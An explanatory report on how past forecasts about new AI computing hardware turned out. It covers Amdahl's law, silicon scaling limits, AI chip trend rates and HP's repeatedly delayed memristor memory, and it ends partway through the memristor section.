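# Predictions about new AI hardware and how they turned out

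## What is being predicted, and how a prediction can be checked

For several decades, companies and researchers have predicted that a new kind of computing hardware would soon overtake the ordinary silicon chip. The candidates have ranged from memory devices that also calculate to processors that use light. Many of their makers now target artificial intelligence (AI), which needs so much arithmetic that any large gain in speed or energy efficiency is worth a great deal of money. Many of these predictions are short-horizon forecasts, with deadlines of ten years or less, and some of those deadlines have passed. Checking them still takes care, because a claim such as "100 times faster" can be true of a laboratory device but not of any machine on sale.

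### The arithmetic behind AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations governed by many stored numbers called weights. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply a list of inputs by a matrix, a computer takes each column in turn, multiplies every input by the matching entry and adds up the products to get one output. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2MNK operations. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) uses this count to measure workload.

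GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, contains matrices of 12,288 by 49,152 weights, according to *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026). Passing one token (a word or part of a word) through one such matrix takes about 1.2 billion operations. The model has many of these matrices, and it uses all of them for every token it writes.

No output depends on another, so the work divides easily among the many small processors in a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers designed GPUs for computer graphics, and scientists began using them for general calculation in the early 2000s. A recent Nvidia card that Dürrmeier and Lerner tested has 24,064 cores for general arithmetic and another 752 "tensor cores" that only multiply matrices and add up the results. Developers have trained and run most AI models on GPUs, so claims about new hardware usually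 compare it with GPUs.

### Silicon scaling and the end of its power benefit

Silicon scaling means making chips faster and cheaper by shrinking ordinary digital silicon transistors. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and for about thirty years shrinking it improved nearly everything at once. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) proposed dividing every dimension and voltage by the same factor κ and multiplying the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. They built transistors at two scales, with κ = 5, and the electrical curves of the small ones closely matched those of the large ones after they rescaled the axes.

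The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through the consequences, with κ typically about 1.4 per generation. The same area holds κ² as many switches, each switch works κ times faster, and each switching event uses 1/κ³ of the energy. Power per unit of area therefore changes by a factor of κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1, which means it stays the same. Each new generation brought about twice the transistors in the same area, running about 1.4 times faster, with no increase in heat.

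Between Intel's 386 of 1986 and its Pentium 4 of 2003, clock frequency rose 200-fold and measured performance rose 1,000-fold (Etiemble 2022, *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*). Designers achieved some of this by redesigning processors to run at higher frequencies than smaller transistors alone would have allowed, and heat per unit of area rose.

Leakage kept chip designers from continuing to lower the voltage as transistors shrank. A transistor that is switched off still passes a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage (the voltage at which the transistor turns on) comes down. Dennard and colleagues had already noted that leakage does not shrink along with the transistor's other properties. In 2005 Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the generation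 of chips with 130-nanometre features, and they called power the "number one problem in modern chip design". With voltage barely falling, adding more transistors and running them faster produced more heat.

Clock frequencies then rose only slowly, from 3 GHz in 2008 to 5 to 6 GHz in 2022 by Etiemble's account, and manufacturers began putting several processor cores on a chip. Hill and Marty, in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, estimated that a single core was about 20 times slower than it would have been had performance kept doubling every 18 months after 2003. Transistors kept shrinking, though, so more fit on a chip, and chips that do many things in parallel, especially GPUs, could use the extra transistors.

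### The candidates

Beyond-silicon hardware is designed to get its gains from physics or devices that conventional silicon chips don't use. The main families overlap somewhat, since an analog chip may use memristors.

- New memory devices, such as the memristor, hold a number as an electrical resistance that persists when the power is off.
- Brain-inspired chips pass brief pulses between artificial neurons, which do little until a pulse arrives.
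- Quantum annealers let a set of qubits, quantum objects that can be in a blend of 0 and 1, settle towards a low-energy arrangement that encodes a good answer to an optimisation problem.
- Optical processors carry numbers in beams of light and multiply them by sending the light through adjustable components.
- Analog electronic chips represent numbers as continuously varying voltages or currents, so that adding two numbers can be as simple as joining two wires.
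- Thermodynamic chips use the random thermal noise in a circuit to produce the random samples that some AI methods require.

Specialised digital chips, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), serve as a comparison group. They are accelerators, chips built for a narrow class of calculations, and they use ordinary silicon transistors in a different arrangement. Their makers had to win over the same customers and compete with the same GPUs as makers of optical and quantum hardware, but could rely on devices and factories that already worked. If forecasts about these chips went wrong as often as forecasts about computing with light or qubits, unfamiliar physics could hardly be the whole explanation.

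### Five parts of a checkable claim

Suppose the founder of an optical computing company says that its chip "will blow everything away in a few years". No outcome could prove the founder wrong. To score the claim, someone has to supply a metric, a system to compare the chip with, a task, a deadline and a standard of success.

The metric is the quantity that is supposed to improve. *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* (Natalino, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares chips by operations per second, operations per second per watt, and operations per second per square millimetre. The choice of metric can change which chip ranks higher. In figures collected in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025), a part-optical processor from Lightmatter has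 a delay of 1 to 10 nanoseconds, compared with 127 nanoseconds for an analog electronic chip from IBM, but the IBM chip does about 12 times as much work per watt.

A headline multiple is an advertised advantage stated as a ratio. It means little until the reader knows the comparator, which is the named chip or system that the new hardware is measured against. *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators* (Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell, 2023) cites an optical device that ran a small neural network 9.4 times faster than Nvidia's P4 GPU and 6.6 times faster than Nvidia's A100 GPU.

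That example also shows why the task matters. The network was LeNet, an early and very small image recogniser. Mickeler, Lion and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* that the matrices of the largest language models exceed what current optical accelerators can handle. Success with LeNet is therefore weak evidence about how optical hardware would perform on those models.

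To be checkable, a prediction needs a date and a standard of success, which could be a laboratory result, a product on sale or wide use. These can be decades apart. A Stanford group built a working computer with 178 carbon nanotube transistors in 2013, and an MIT group built a 16-bit microprocessor with 14,000 in 2019. Both were real achievements, but Etiemble notes that Intel's 16-bit 8086 had 29,000 transistors in 1978. Some headline improvement figures do not describe laboratory results at all. Meech and colleagues examine a prediction that optical hardware would use over 100,000 times less energy per basic operation than an A100. It assumed signal converters that need 32 times less energy per bit than the existing ones used as its starting point. The same researchers predicted a factor of 100 with existing converters.

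With all five parts filled in, the founder's boast might read: by 31 December 2031, at least one company will sell an optical processor with which a complete server, running a named language model at unchanged accuracy, produces ten times as many tokens per joule as the most efficient GPU server on sale that day. The factor of ten is a judgement about what "blow away" should mean, but it has some support. Meech and colleagues say a new accelerator needs at least a tenfold gain across a large family of applications to succeed commercially. Etiemble, reviewing sixty years of electronics, also concludes that the main requirement for a new technology is an order-of-magnitude gain. He makes an exception for technologies that start without a large lead but are cheaper, smaller or easier to scale, as the silicon transistors now in use were when they displaced a faster predecessor.

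### Why a hundredfold device may give a machine 2.5 times as fast

The rewritten boast is about a complete server, because a new device usually speeds up only part of the work. Amdahl's law is the standard tool for this problem. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against "prophets" who had said for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits and that only many computers working together could bring real progress. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs were data housekeeping, which extra processors could not share. He estimated that even if a specialised machine cut that overhead to a half or a third, total throughput could rise only five to seven times.

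Amdahl's paper contains no equation. In the modern version, which Hill and Marty give in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, f is the share of the work that the new hardware speeds up, k is the speed-up of that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole task. Let the task originally take one unit of time. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, and the accelerated part now takes f/k. Dividing the old time by the new gives

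S = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

If f = 0.6 and k = 100, the new time is 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406, so S is about 2.46. Even if the device did its share instantly, S would be only 2.5.

| Share sped up (f) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The predicted gain depends mostly on f, which is easy to get wrong because it is a share of running time, not of arithmetic. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, timed the training of BERT, a language model from Google, on Nvidia's V100 GPUs. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the time. Much of the remaining time was spent moving numbers to and from memory for simple operations. With k = 100, using 0.998 for f gives a predicted gain of about 83-fold, while the correct value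 of 0.61 gives 2.5-fold.

Newer hardware has not removed the gap. On Nvidia's later H100, Mickeler and colleagues found that softmax, a step that turns raw scores into proportions, took 22% of the time in the language model GPT-2 with long inputs, though it was only 0.56% of the operations. They used code that keeps the steps separate to time each one, and software that merges the steps reduces the problem considerably. Each step's share of the running time also depends on the workload. In one model profiled in *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025), matrix multiplication fell from around half of the running time as the GPU handled more requests at once, while attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, rose from about 5% to over 40%. Attention also contains matrix products, so the right f depends on which of them the device can take over.

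The formula overstates the gain for analog and optical hardware because it leaves out the time needed to convert data from digital memory into voltages or light and back again. If conversion takes a share c of the original time, the denominator grows by c. In the example above, a c of 0.1 cuts the gain from 2.5 to 2.0. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) likewise notes that steps such as softmax can reduce the benefit of analog chips if they force frequent conversions.

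To measure how much this sort of limit matters in practice, Meech and colleagues profiled 27 programs and estimated how much faster each would run if an optical accelerator performed Fourier transforms and convolutions instantly and moving data took no time. The median speedup was 1.94 times. Only two programs sped up more than tenfold, and both consisted entirely of the accelerated operations. Meech and colleagues consider neural-network hardware a more promising target, so the median should not be applied to AI. The study does show that a headline multiple can far exceed the system gain, which is the advantage that remains when a whole machine runs a whole task, with memory, conversion and communication counted.

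A fair objection to treating Amdahl's law as conclusive is that it assumes a fixed task, while people with faster machines tend to set them larger problems. Justin Rattner of Intel argued in a 2007 note printed with Amdahl's paper that as problems grow, the part that cannot be shared out among processors may become negligible. Engineers also work on whatever has become the bottleneck. A low S today is therefore a reason to ask what else must change before the deadline, and whether anyone is working on it.

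### The moving baseline and the five outcomes

Conventional chips improve while a new device is in development, so an advantage that was real when announced can disappear before the device is released. Suppose a prototype outperforms today's best GPU tenfold and takes five years to reach the market. If GPU performance doubles every two and a half years, GPUs will be four times better by launch, and the new device's lead will have shrunk to 2.5 times. Software also improves the performance of existing chips. Ivanov and colleagues trained BERT 1.19 times faster on the same GPUs by reorganising how data moved. A forecast that a device will beat "today's chips" is therefore much easier to fulfil than a forecast that it will beat the chips of the deadline year, and a fair score has to use whichever comparison the forecaster chose.

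A forecast counts as met if the promised result arrived by the deadline and to the promised standard. If the forecast promised a product, a laboratory result is not enough. A forecast that proved too cautious also counts as met, but the report should note the size of the error. A forecast is met late if the forecaster's hardware achieved the result after the deadline, and met by someone else if the capability came from another company or another kind of hardware. This category is separate because a forecaster can be right about what computers will do but wrong about which ones will do it. An investor would care more about which computers succeed, and a government planner about what they can do. A forecast is missed if the deadline has passed and nobody has delivered the result, and still open if the deadline lies ahead.

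Many forecasts lack one or two of the five parts, most often the comparator or the task. Whoever checks the forecast then has to fill in the missing part with what the forecaster's audience would reasonably have understood at the time. If two plausible readings lead to different verdicts, both belong in the record, because choosing one after the fact would bias the base rate (the share of comparable past forecasts that came true).

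## Conventional chips: forecasts of a stall and what happened

Because silicon chips keep improving, anyone who predicts that new hardware will overtake them is also predicting how fast silicon will improve. Forecasters have been both too optimistic about silicon, predicting speeds that chips never reached, and too pessimistic, announcing limits that engineers then worked around.

### Forecasts of 10 GHz, and of the end

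In 1996, Albert Yu, who headed Intel's microprocessor group, predicted that a processor in 2011 would have a billion transistors and run at 10 GHz. In the 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, their shared planning document, chipmakers projected clock speeds of about 11.5 GHz for 2010 and nearly 29 GHz for 2016. Processors had still not passed 6 GHz by 2022, because designers could not switch the transistors that fast without overheating the chip. Yu was right about the number of transistors, since Intel was selling processors with more than a billion well before 2011.

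Forecasts of a stall go back at least to the "prophets" Amdahl complained about in 1967. Single processors did fall behind their old trend, but more than thirty-five years later.

A more specific warning concerned leakage. Leakage power rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to roughly 10% at 100 nanometres, and in the early 2000s the industry's roadmap projected that leakage would dominate power use by the end of the decade. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) concludes that this did not happen. It cites a 2013 study in which switching still took most of the power, and a 2014 study that put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy. In the 2010s manufacturers also moved to FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin of silicon, which leak far less than flat transistors. A warning like this can help prevent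 what it predicts, because engineers who believe it work on the problem.

Some predicted limits are impossible to check. Ho and colleagues mention a 2005 estimate that the technology of the day would be limited to about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. The estimate had no error range, so they could not tell whether later GPUs contradict it.

### Bell and Gray's forecast for 2047

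Gordon Bell, a former head of research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and Jim Gray, his colleague at Microsoft, made a fifty-year forecast in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997). They called it "safe to predict" that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times more powerful than those of 1997. They added that the factor would be 10 billion if processing, storage and networks kept improving 1.6-fold a year.

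The lower figure was based on a 1994 industry roadmap, which projected that the number of transistors per chip would grow 450-fold between 1997 and 2010. After that, growth by another factor of 225 over 37 years, or 16% a year, would be enough to reach that figure.

The deadline is two decades away, but the forecast doesn't specify a metric or a task, and on one reading it has already come true. A desktop processor in 1997 performed at most a few hundred million floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) a second. Nvidia's 2022 H100 GPU performs 989 trillion, at lower precision, a gain of over a millionfold. The forecast is still open if it refers to a single processor core running an ordinary program, which is nowhere near 100,000 times faster than in 1997.

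Bell and Gray also said that Bell's past forecasts about software, such as speech recognition, tended to be optimistic, while his hardware forecasts were usually conservative. As an example, they cited his 1975 prediction that a million-dollar shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would sell for $8,000 in 1997. They judged this accurate, though Bell had not foreseen that manufacturers would be selling 100 million personal computers a year. The prediction implies that the price would fall by about 20% a year, the rate Bell and Gray give as typical for complete systems. So Bell extrapolated the price well but was conservative about the size of the market.

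This is one forecaster's assessment of his own record, and it does not apply to the industry. The clock-speed forecasts were far too optimistic, and so was part of the roadmap that Bell and Gray relied on. It predicted 8-gigabyte memory chips by 2010, but the chips on sale that year held about half a gigabyte at most.

Bell and Gray's other lesson, that a vision may be clear while "our grasp of future technologies is probably completely wrong", has held up better. They drew it from Charles Babbage, who designed digital computers out of gears, and Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 imagined something like a hypertext library that ran on dry photography. Both men's predictions count as met by someone else.

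### How fast AI chips are improving

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed measurements of current AI hardware. The table combines its *What you need to know about AI chips* and *Trends in AI*, both updated in November 2026.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per chip | 1.6-fold | since 2015 |
| Performance per dollar, by chip generation | about 1.3-fold | since the early 2010s |
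| Performance per dollar, average of all purchases | 1.49-fold | since 2023 |
| Operations per joule, leading chips | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold | recent years |

The 1.49-fold rate is an average over three years of uneven progress. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because those years included only one jump, the average is a weak basis for forecasting the next five.

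I give a range for energy efficiency because Epoch AI's overview reports a gain of 40% a year but also a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) correctly gives the doubling time at 40% a year as about two years. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year, which is closer to the lower figure.

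All these rates describe chips, not systems. The performance figures in Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators, come from manufacturers' datasheets, so they are peak speeds that real programs seldom reach. Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. That total rises when factories make more chips, even if the chips are no better.

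Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar. But Nvidia's margins are high, so a rival may beat it on price only by accepting a smaller profit. Some specialised chips, such as Google's TPU v6e, also offer more performance per dollar than the average purchase, so a rival's apparent advantage depends on which chip it is compared with.

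### Where the gains come from

Most of the growth in operations per chip comes from transistors and chip design. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes this growth of about 35% a year to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. Number formats and tensor cores added further gains.

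Dividing the 1.6-fold annual total by 1.35 leaves growth of about 18% a year from number formats and tensor cores, or roughly fivefold over a decade. That is plausible, because common formats have shrunk from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's throughput. But the split is uncertain. An older Epoch AI estimate put growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year, which would leave more for formats.

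Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats further. Unless another source of growth speeds up, growth per chip should slow from 60% a year towards 35%.

Better packaging, which operation counts mostly don't measure, could partly compensate. Manufacturers now mount stacks of fast memory in the same package as the processor, so that its arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an estimate by Jason Li that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Dividing the first figure by the second cancels the growth in the number of chips and leaves a factor of about 1.8, an unknown part of which is due to packaging.

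### Why AI gets cheaper faster than chips do

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than any of these hardware rates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Over three years, that price fell on average by 47% per quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

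The fall is fastest when a score is new, at 66% per quarter, and slows to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

Hardware explains only a small part of this fall. A newer model can reach the same test score with less arithmetic per question, which makes it cheaper to run on the same GPU. Roodman and Bye describe the fall as six times faster than that of computing hardware. On a logarithmic scale, a sixth of a 13-fold yearly fall is about 1.5-fold, close to the 1.49-fold rate in the table.

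*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, reports a slower overall fall in price, by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributes it to economic forces, hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at openly available models, which limits the effect of competition, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. They attributed a fall of about threefold a year to algorithms, a figure quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

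Estimates of how fast prices are falling also depend heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices and adjusted it for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, which is only about a halving. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, increased token use faster than the price per token fell. Leaving out the benchmarks that Zhu flagged because models may have seen the answers in training changed the index's annual rate of decline by 0.49 log points, so the estimate is rough.

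A new device can often run the improved models too, and then the software gains benefit both it and conventional chips and cancel out in a comparison. Someone who ignored this and took 13-fold a year as the moving baseline would expect a 370,000-fold improvement in five years and dismiss every new device.

### The physical limit

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much more efficient conventional processors can become. They studied CMOS, the kind of transistor circuit used in nearly all digital chips, which spends energy mainly on switching transistors and charging the wires between them. In their model the energy of one arithmetic operation is

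E = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

Here N is the number of transistors switched, each of which charges one wire, and Q is the energy lost per switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes per volt), L is the length of each wire and V is the supply voltage.

Ho and colleagues based Q on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and added a margin for reliability. They varied N from 30 to 3,000 for an operation on 4-bit numbers. They allowed the voltage to drop from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6, the wires to shorten from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and the capacitance to improve up to tenfold. Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

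To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Chips that improved by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022 would reach the central estimate around 2038, or around 2043 if efficiency doubled every 2.7 years.

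In practice chips may stall sooner, because the model counts the energy used by short wires inside an arithmetic unit but not the energy used to fetch data from memory. Fetching one bit from a memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times the energy of a whole 16-bit operation. The limit also applies only to digital chips that keep memory and logic apart and lose their switching energy as heat. Ho and colleagues excluded optical and analog hardware, memristors that compute where they store data, and reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy. The estimate therefore supports developing alternatives to silicon but doesn't make the work urgent.

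Efficiency also doesn't translate directly into savings. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for it would cost about $3,000. A rival chip that used no power would therefore have saved its buyer about a tenth of the H100's price. Power use matters more where the local grid can't supply enough electricity, because some chips then stand idle.

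### IBM's 0.7-nanometre projection

In June 2026, IBM (2026) announced a "sub-1 nanometer" chip technology, the latest evidence that silicon scaling can continue. The 0.7-nanometre label refers to a manufacturing generation, not the width of any part. IBM stacks transistors on top of one another and fits nearly 100 billion of them on a chip the size of a fingernail, about twice as many as on its 2-nanometre chip of 2021. It projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than the earlier chip. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that both figures are projections from research results and that no single chip would deliver both gains at once.

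IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* presents these same gains as established fact. It also contains an estimate that an AI accelerator made this way could perform 9,000 trillion operations a second, six times as many as "today's popular AI accelerators". This comparison is with accelerators now on sale rather than with 2-nanometre chips. Those accelerators use older manufacturing processes, so the sixfold gain spans several generations.

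IBM expects production to begin in five years at the earliest, and its previous announcement suggests that wide use would take longer. IBM (2021) projected that 2-nanometre chips would offer 45% more performance, or use 75% less energy, than the 7-nanometre chips of the time. The company now expects them to be widely adopted only towards the end of the decade. Doubling density in five years means growth of about 15% a year, which is far below the 60% that Bell and Gray reported in 1997 but almost exactly the rate their lower forecast requires.

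### How wrong a trend forecast can be

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends, and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. One simple method at least comes with an error estimate. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's performance as a random walk with drift: each year it rises by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation s. For a forecast t years ahead, based on m years of data,

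variance of the log forecast = s²(t + t²/m)

The first term is the variance of the sum of t future shocks, each with variance s². The second comes from estimating the drift from past data. With m years of data, that estimate has variance s²/m. The same error is added every year, so after t years the variance of the accumulated error is t²s²/m.

If chips have improved 1.4-fold a year, s is 0.2 and there are 15 years of data, the central forecast for five years ahead is 1.4⁵, or 5.4-fold. The variance is 0.04 × (5 + 25/15) = 0.267, and its square root is 0.52. Since e^0.52 is about 1.68, the one-sigma range runs from 5.4/1.68 to 5.4 × 1.68, or about 3.2-fold to 9-fold. The outcome should fall in this range about two times in three. A new device that is ten times better than today's chips and takes five years to arrive would most likely be about 1.9 times better than the conventional chips available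 by then. At the ends of the range it would be 3.1 or 1.1 times better, and there is roughly a one in nine chance that it would be no better at all.

The formula assumes that the trend continues. Clock frequency rose 200-fold between 1986 and 2003, or about 37% a year. Extrapolating at that rate from about 3 GHz in 2003, with the same s, gives 27 GHz for 2010 and a one-sigma range of 14 to 50 GHz. The chipmakers' projection of 11.5 GHz was lower, but processors in 2010 still ran at only about a third of that speed.

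## New memory devices: HP's memristor and 3D XPoint

Chipmakers misjudged how quickly a familiar technology would improve. Hewlett-Packard (HP) tried to predict something harder, when a device that nobody had mass-produced would be ready to sell. Between 2010 and 2016, it gave several dates for memory made from memristors and met none of them. In the same period, Intel and Micron developed a rival memory, 3D XPoint, which reached the market but delivered only a small fraction of its advertised advantage.

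### How a memristor stores a bit

In an ordinary resistor the voltage is the current times a fixed resistance. A memristor's resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it:

v = M(q) × i

Here v is the voltage, i is the current, q is the total charge that has flowed so far and M(q) is the resistance at that point. Current in one direction lowers the resistance, and current in the other raises it. When the current stops, q stops changing and so does the resistance. A low resistance can stand for a 1 and a high resistance for a 0, so the device keeps its bit with the power off. Leon Chua, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, predicted such a component in 1971.

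Stan Williams and his team at HP came across a memristor by accident. According to MIT Technology Review (2015), they were trying to make switches out of single layers of molecules, and after years of erratic results they realised that the switching came from the titanium they had used as glue. HP announced the memristor in 2008. HP's later version was a film of titanium dioxide a few nanometres thick between two electrodes. A voltage moves oxygen atoms within the film, which opens or closes a path for current. In one demonstration this changed the resistance by a factor of a thousand.

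Such a device mattered because computers keep data in two places. Flash chips and hard disks hold a lot and retain it without power, but they are slow. Working memory, or DRAM, is at least 10,000 times faster, but it holds less and loses its data when the power fails. Computers therefore spend much of their time copying data between the two. HP estimated that about a third of the code in typical data-analysis software does only this. A memory as fast as DRAM and as permanent as flash would make the copying unnecessary. Researchers also wanted to use memristors as artificial synapses in brain-inspired chips and to do arithmetic inside the memory.

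HP's claims about memristor speed varied. Williams told Communications of the ACM that memristor chips would run at least 10 times faster than equivalent flash chips on a tenth of the power. In 2010, HP officials said the chips would be 100 times faster, according to Silicon UK's *HP, Hynix To Manufacture Memristors*.

### Six years of deadlines

On 31 August 2010 HP announced that it would develop memristor memory with Hynix (now SK Hynix), a South Korean memory chip maker. The Associated Press's *HP finds partner to build memristors into chips* (2010) reported that the first products could come within three years.

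In October 2011, Williams said he planned to put a chip on the market "to go up against flash within a year and a ..." (Mearian, 2011), which would have been spring 2013. An HP spokeswoman then said the press had misinterpreted Williams, and that the end of 2013 was a goal, not a promise. Others remembered the date as summer 2013.

Williams gave the next date at a panel discussion in 2012. According to Brown's *How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics* (2012), he said that HP would have "something technologically viable by the end of next year" and that the timing of a launch was a separate and delicate matter. He gave no launch date in the published discussion. TechSpot took his remarks to mean a launch in 2014 at the earliest, and TOP500's *About Memristors and Other Cannibals* (2012) took them to mean around the end of 2014.

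In 2013 Martin Fink, HP's chief technology officer, said HP would start making 100-terabyte memristor drives in 2018, according to The Register's *HP starts a memristor-based space program to launch ... THE MACHINE*. In June 2014, Fink and the chief executive, Meg Whitman, announced The Machine, a new kind of computer built around one huge pool of memristor memory. About three-quarters of HP's researchers were working on it. AIwire's *HP Puts Memristors At The Heart Of A New Machine* (2014) gives the schedule: sample chips in 2015, memory modules in 2016, small devices in 2017 and the full architecture by the end of the decade.

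The table lists the dates HP gave for the first memristor memory product. It leaves out the 100-terabyte drive, which is much harder to build than a first chip. Where HP gave only a year, the table uses the end of that year.

| Date of statement | Promised for | Years away | Movement since the last statement | Movement per year passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | end of 2013 | 3.3 | | |
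| October 2011 | end of 2013 | 2.2 | none in 1.1 years | 0 |
| Mid-2012 | end of 2014 (as the press read it) | 2.5 | 1 year in 0.7 years | 1.4 |
| June 2014 | end of 2016 | 2.6 | 2 years in 2.0 years | 1.0 |
| November 2016 | end of 2019 (any fast permanent memory) | 3.1 | 3 years in 2.5 years | 1.2 |

In the last column, 0 means the project is on schedule, 1 means the product is as far away as it was before, and anything above 1 means it is further away. Over the whole period, the predicted date slipped by six years in a little over six years, so the product was always two or three years away. The last row makes HP's record look better than it was, because in the 2016 roadmap HP no longer said that the memory would be made of memristors.

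A reader of the June 2014 announcement could have used this record to correct its date. By then the date had slipped three years in 3.8 years, or about 0.79 years per year, so each year brought the product only 0.21 years nearer. At that pace, the remaining 2.6 years would take 2.6/0.21, or about 12 years, putting the product in late 2026 instead of 2016. This estimate is very rough because it uses so few data points, but it was a much better guide than the roadmap.

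### The Machine without memristors

Fink based his case for The Machine on a comparison with the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer from 2011. K performed 28.8 billion random memory updates a second and drew 12.6 megawatts. Eight racks of The Machine would perform 168 billion and draw 160 kilowatts, which is about six times the speed at 1/79 of the power, or about 460 times less energy per update. But Fink was comparing a working computer with a plan, and K would be eight or nine years old by the end of the decade.

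HP also used a cluster of powerful servers to simulate The Machine, whose speed advantage depended on memory chips that did not exist. MIT Technology Review reports that the simulated computer searched 80 million images for the closest matches to a photo in 50 milliseconds, while a high-end HP server took about two seconds, or about 40 times as long.

By June 2015 HP had decided to build the first Machine without memristors. Engadget's *HP abandons futuristic tech for its futuristic supercomputer* quotes Fink as saying, "We way over-associated this with the memristor." The prototype would use DRAM, and software would imitate permanent memory. In a blog post reproduced by 404 Tech Support (2015), Fink wrote that HP still intended to use memristors but that getting them from "lab to fab" was slow and difficult. The Register's *A closer look at HPE's 'The Machine'* (2016) describes the new plan's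 three phases: a prototype with 320 terabytes of DRAM, then a version with another kind of permanent memory, and finally the memristor version.

Fink promised a working prototype by June 2016. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which had taken over the project when HP split in two, unveiled one that November. At the same event, HPE made clear it would not sell The Machine as a complete system. One of its slides, quoted in The Register's *RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016* (2016), gave the goal as "to demonstrate progress, not develop products".

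A larger prototype followed in May 2017. It had 160 terabytes of memory spread over 40 connected units, and HPE (2017) called it the world's largest single-memory computer. The prototype tested whether many processors could share one pool of memory over optical links, but it could not test the merging of memory and storage because all of its memory was DRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off. HPE (2018) describes a memory feature for its Superdome Flex servers as a "key technology output" of the project.

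HP missed its deadlines for the flash replacement, the 2016 memory modules and The Machine itself. In March 2018, Nimbus Data announced a 100-terabyte drive built from ordinary flash, so the forecast of such a drive in 2018 counts as met, though not by HP.

### Why the dates slipped

HP's explanations changed over the years. In 2012 Williams blamed economics. He said the science and technology were "the easy part" and any chip factory could make memristors "tomorrow". The difficulty was that memristors would reduce Hynix's sales of flash, which earned the company much of its money.

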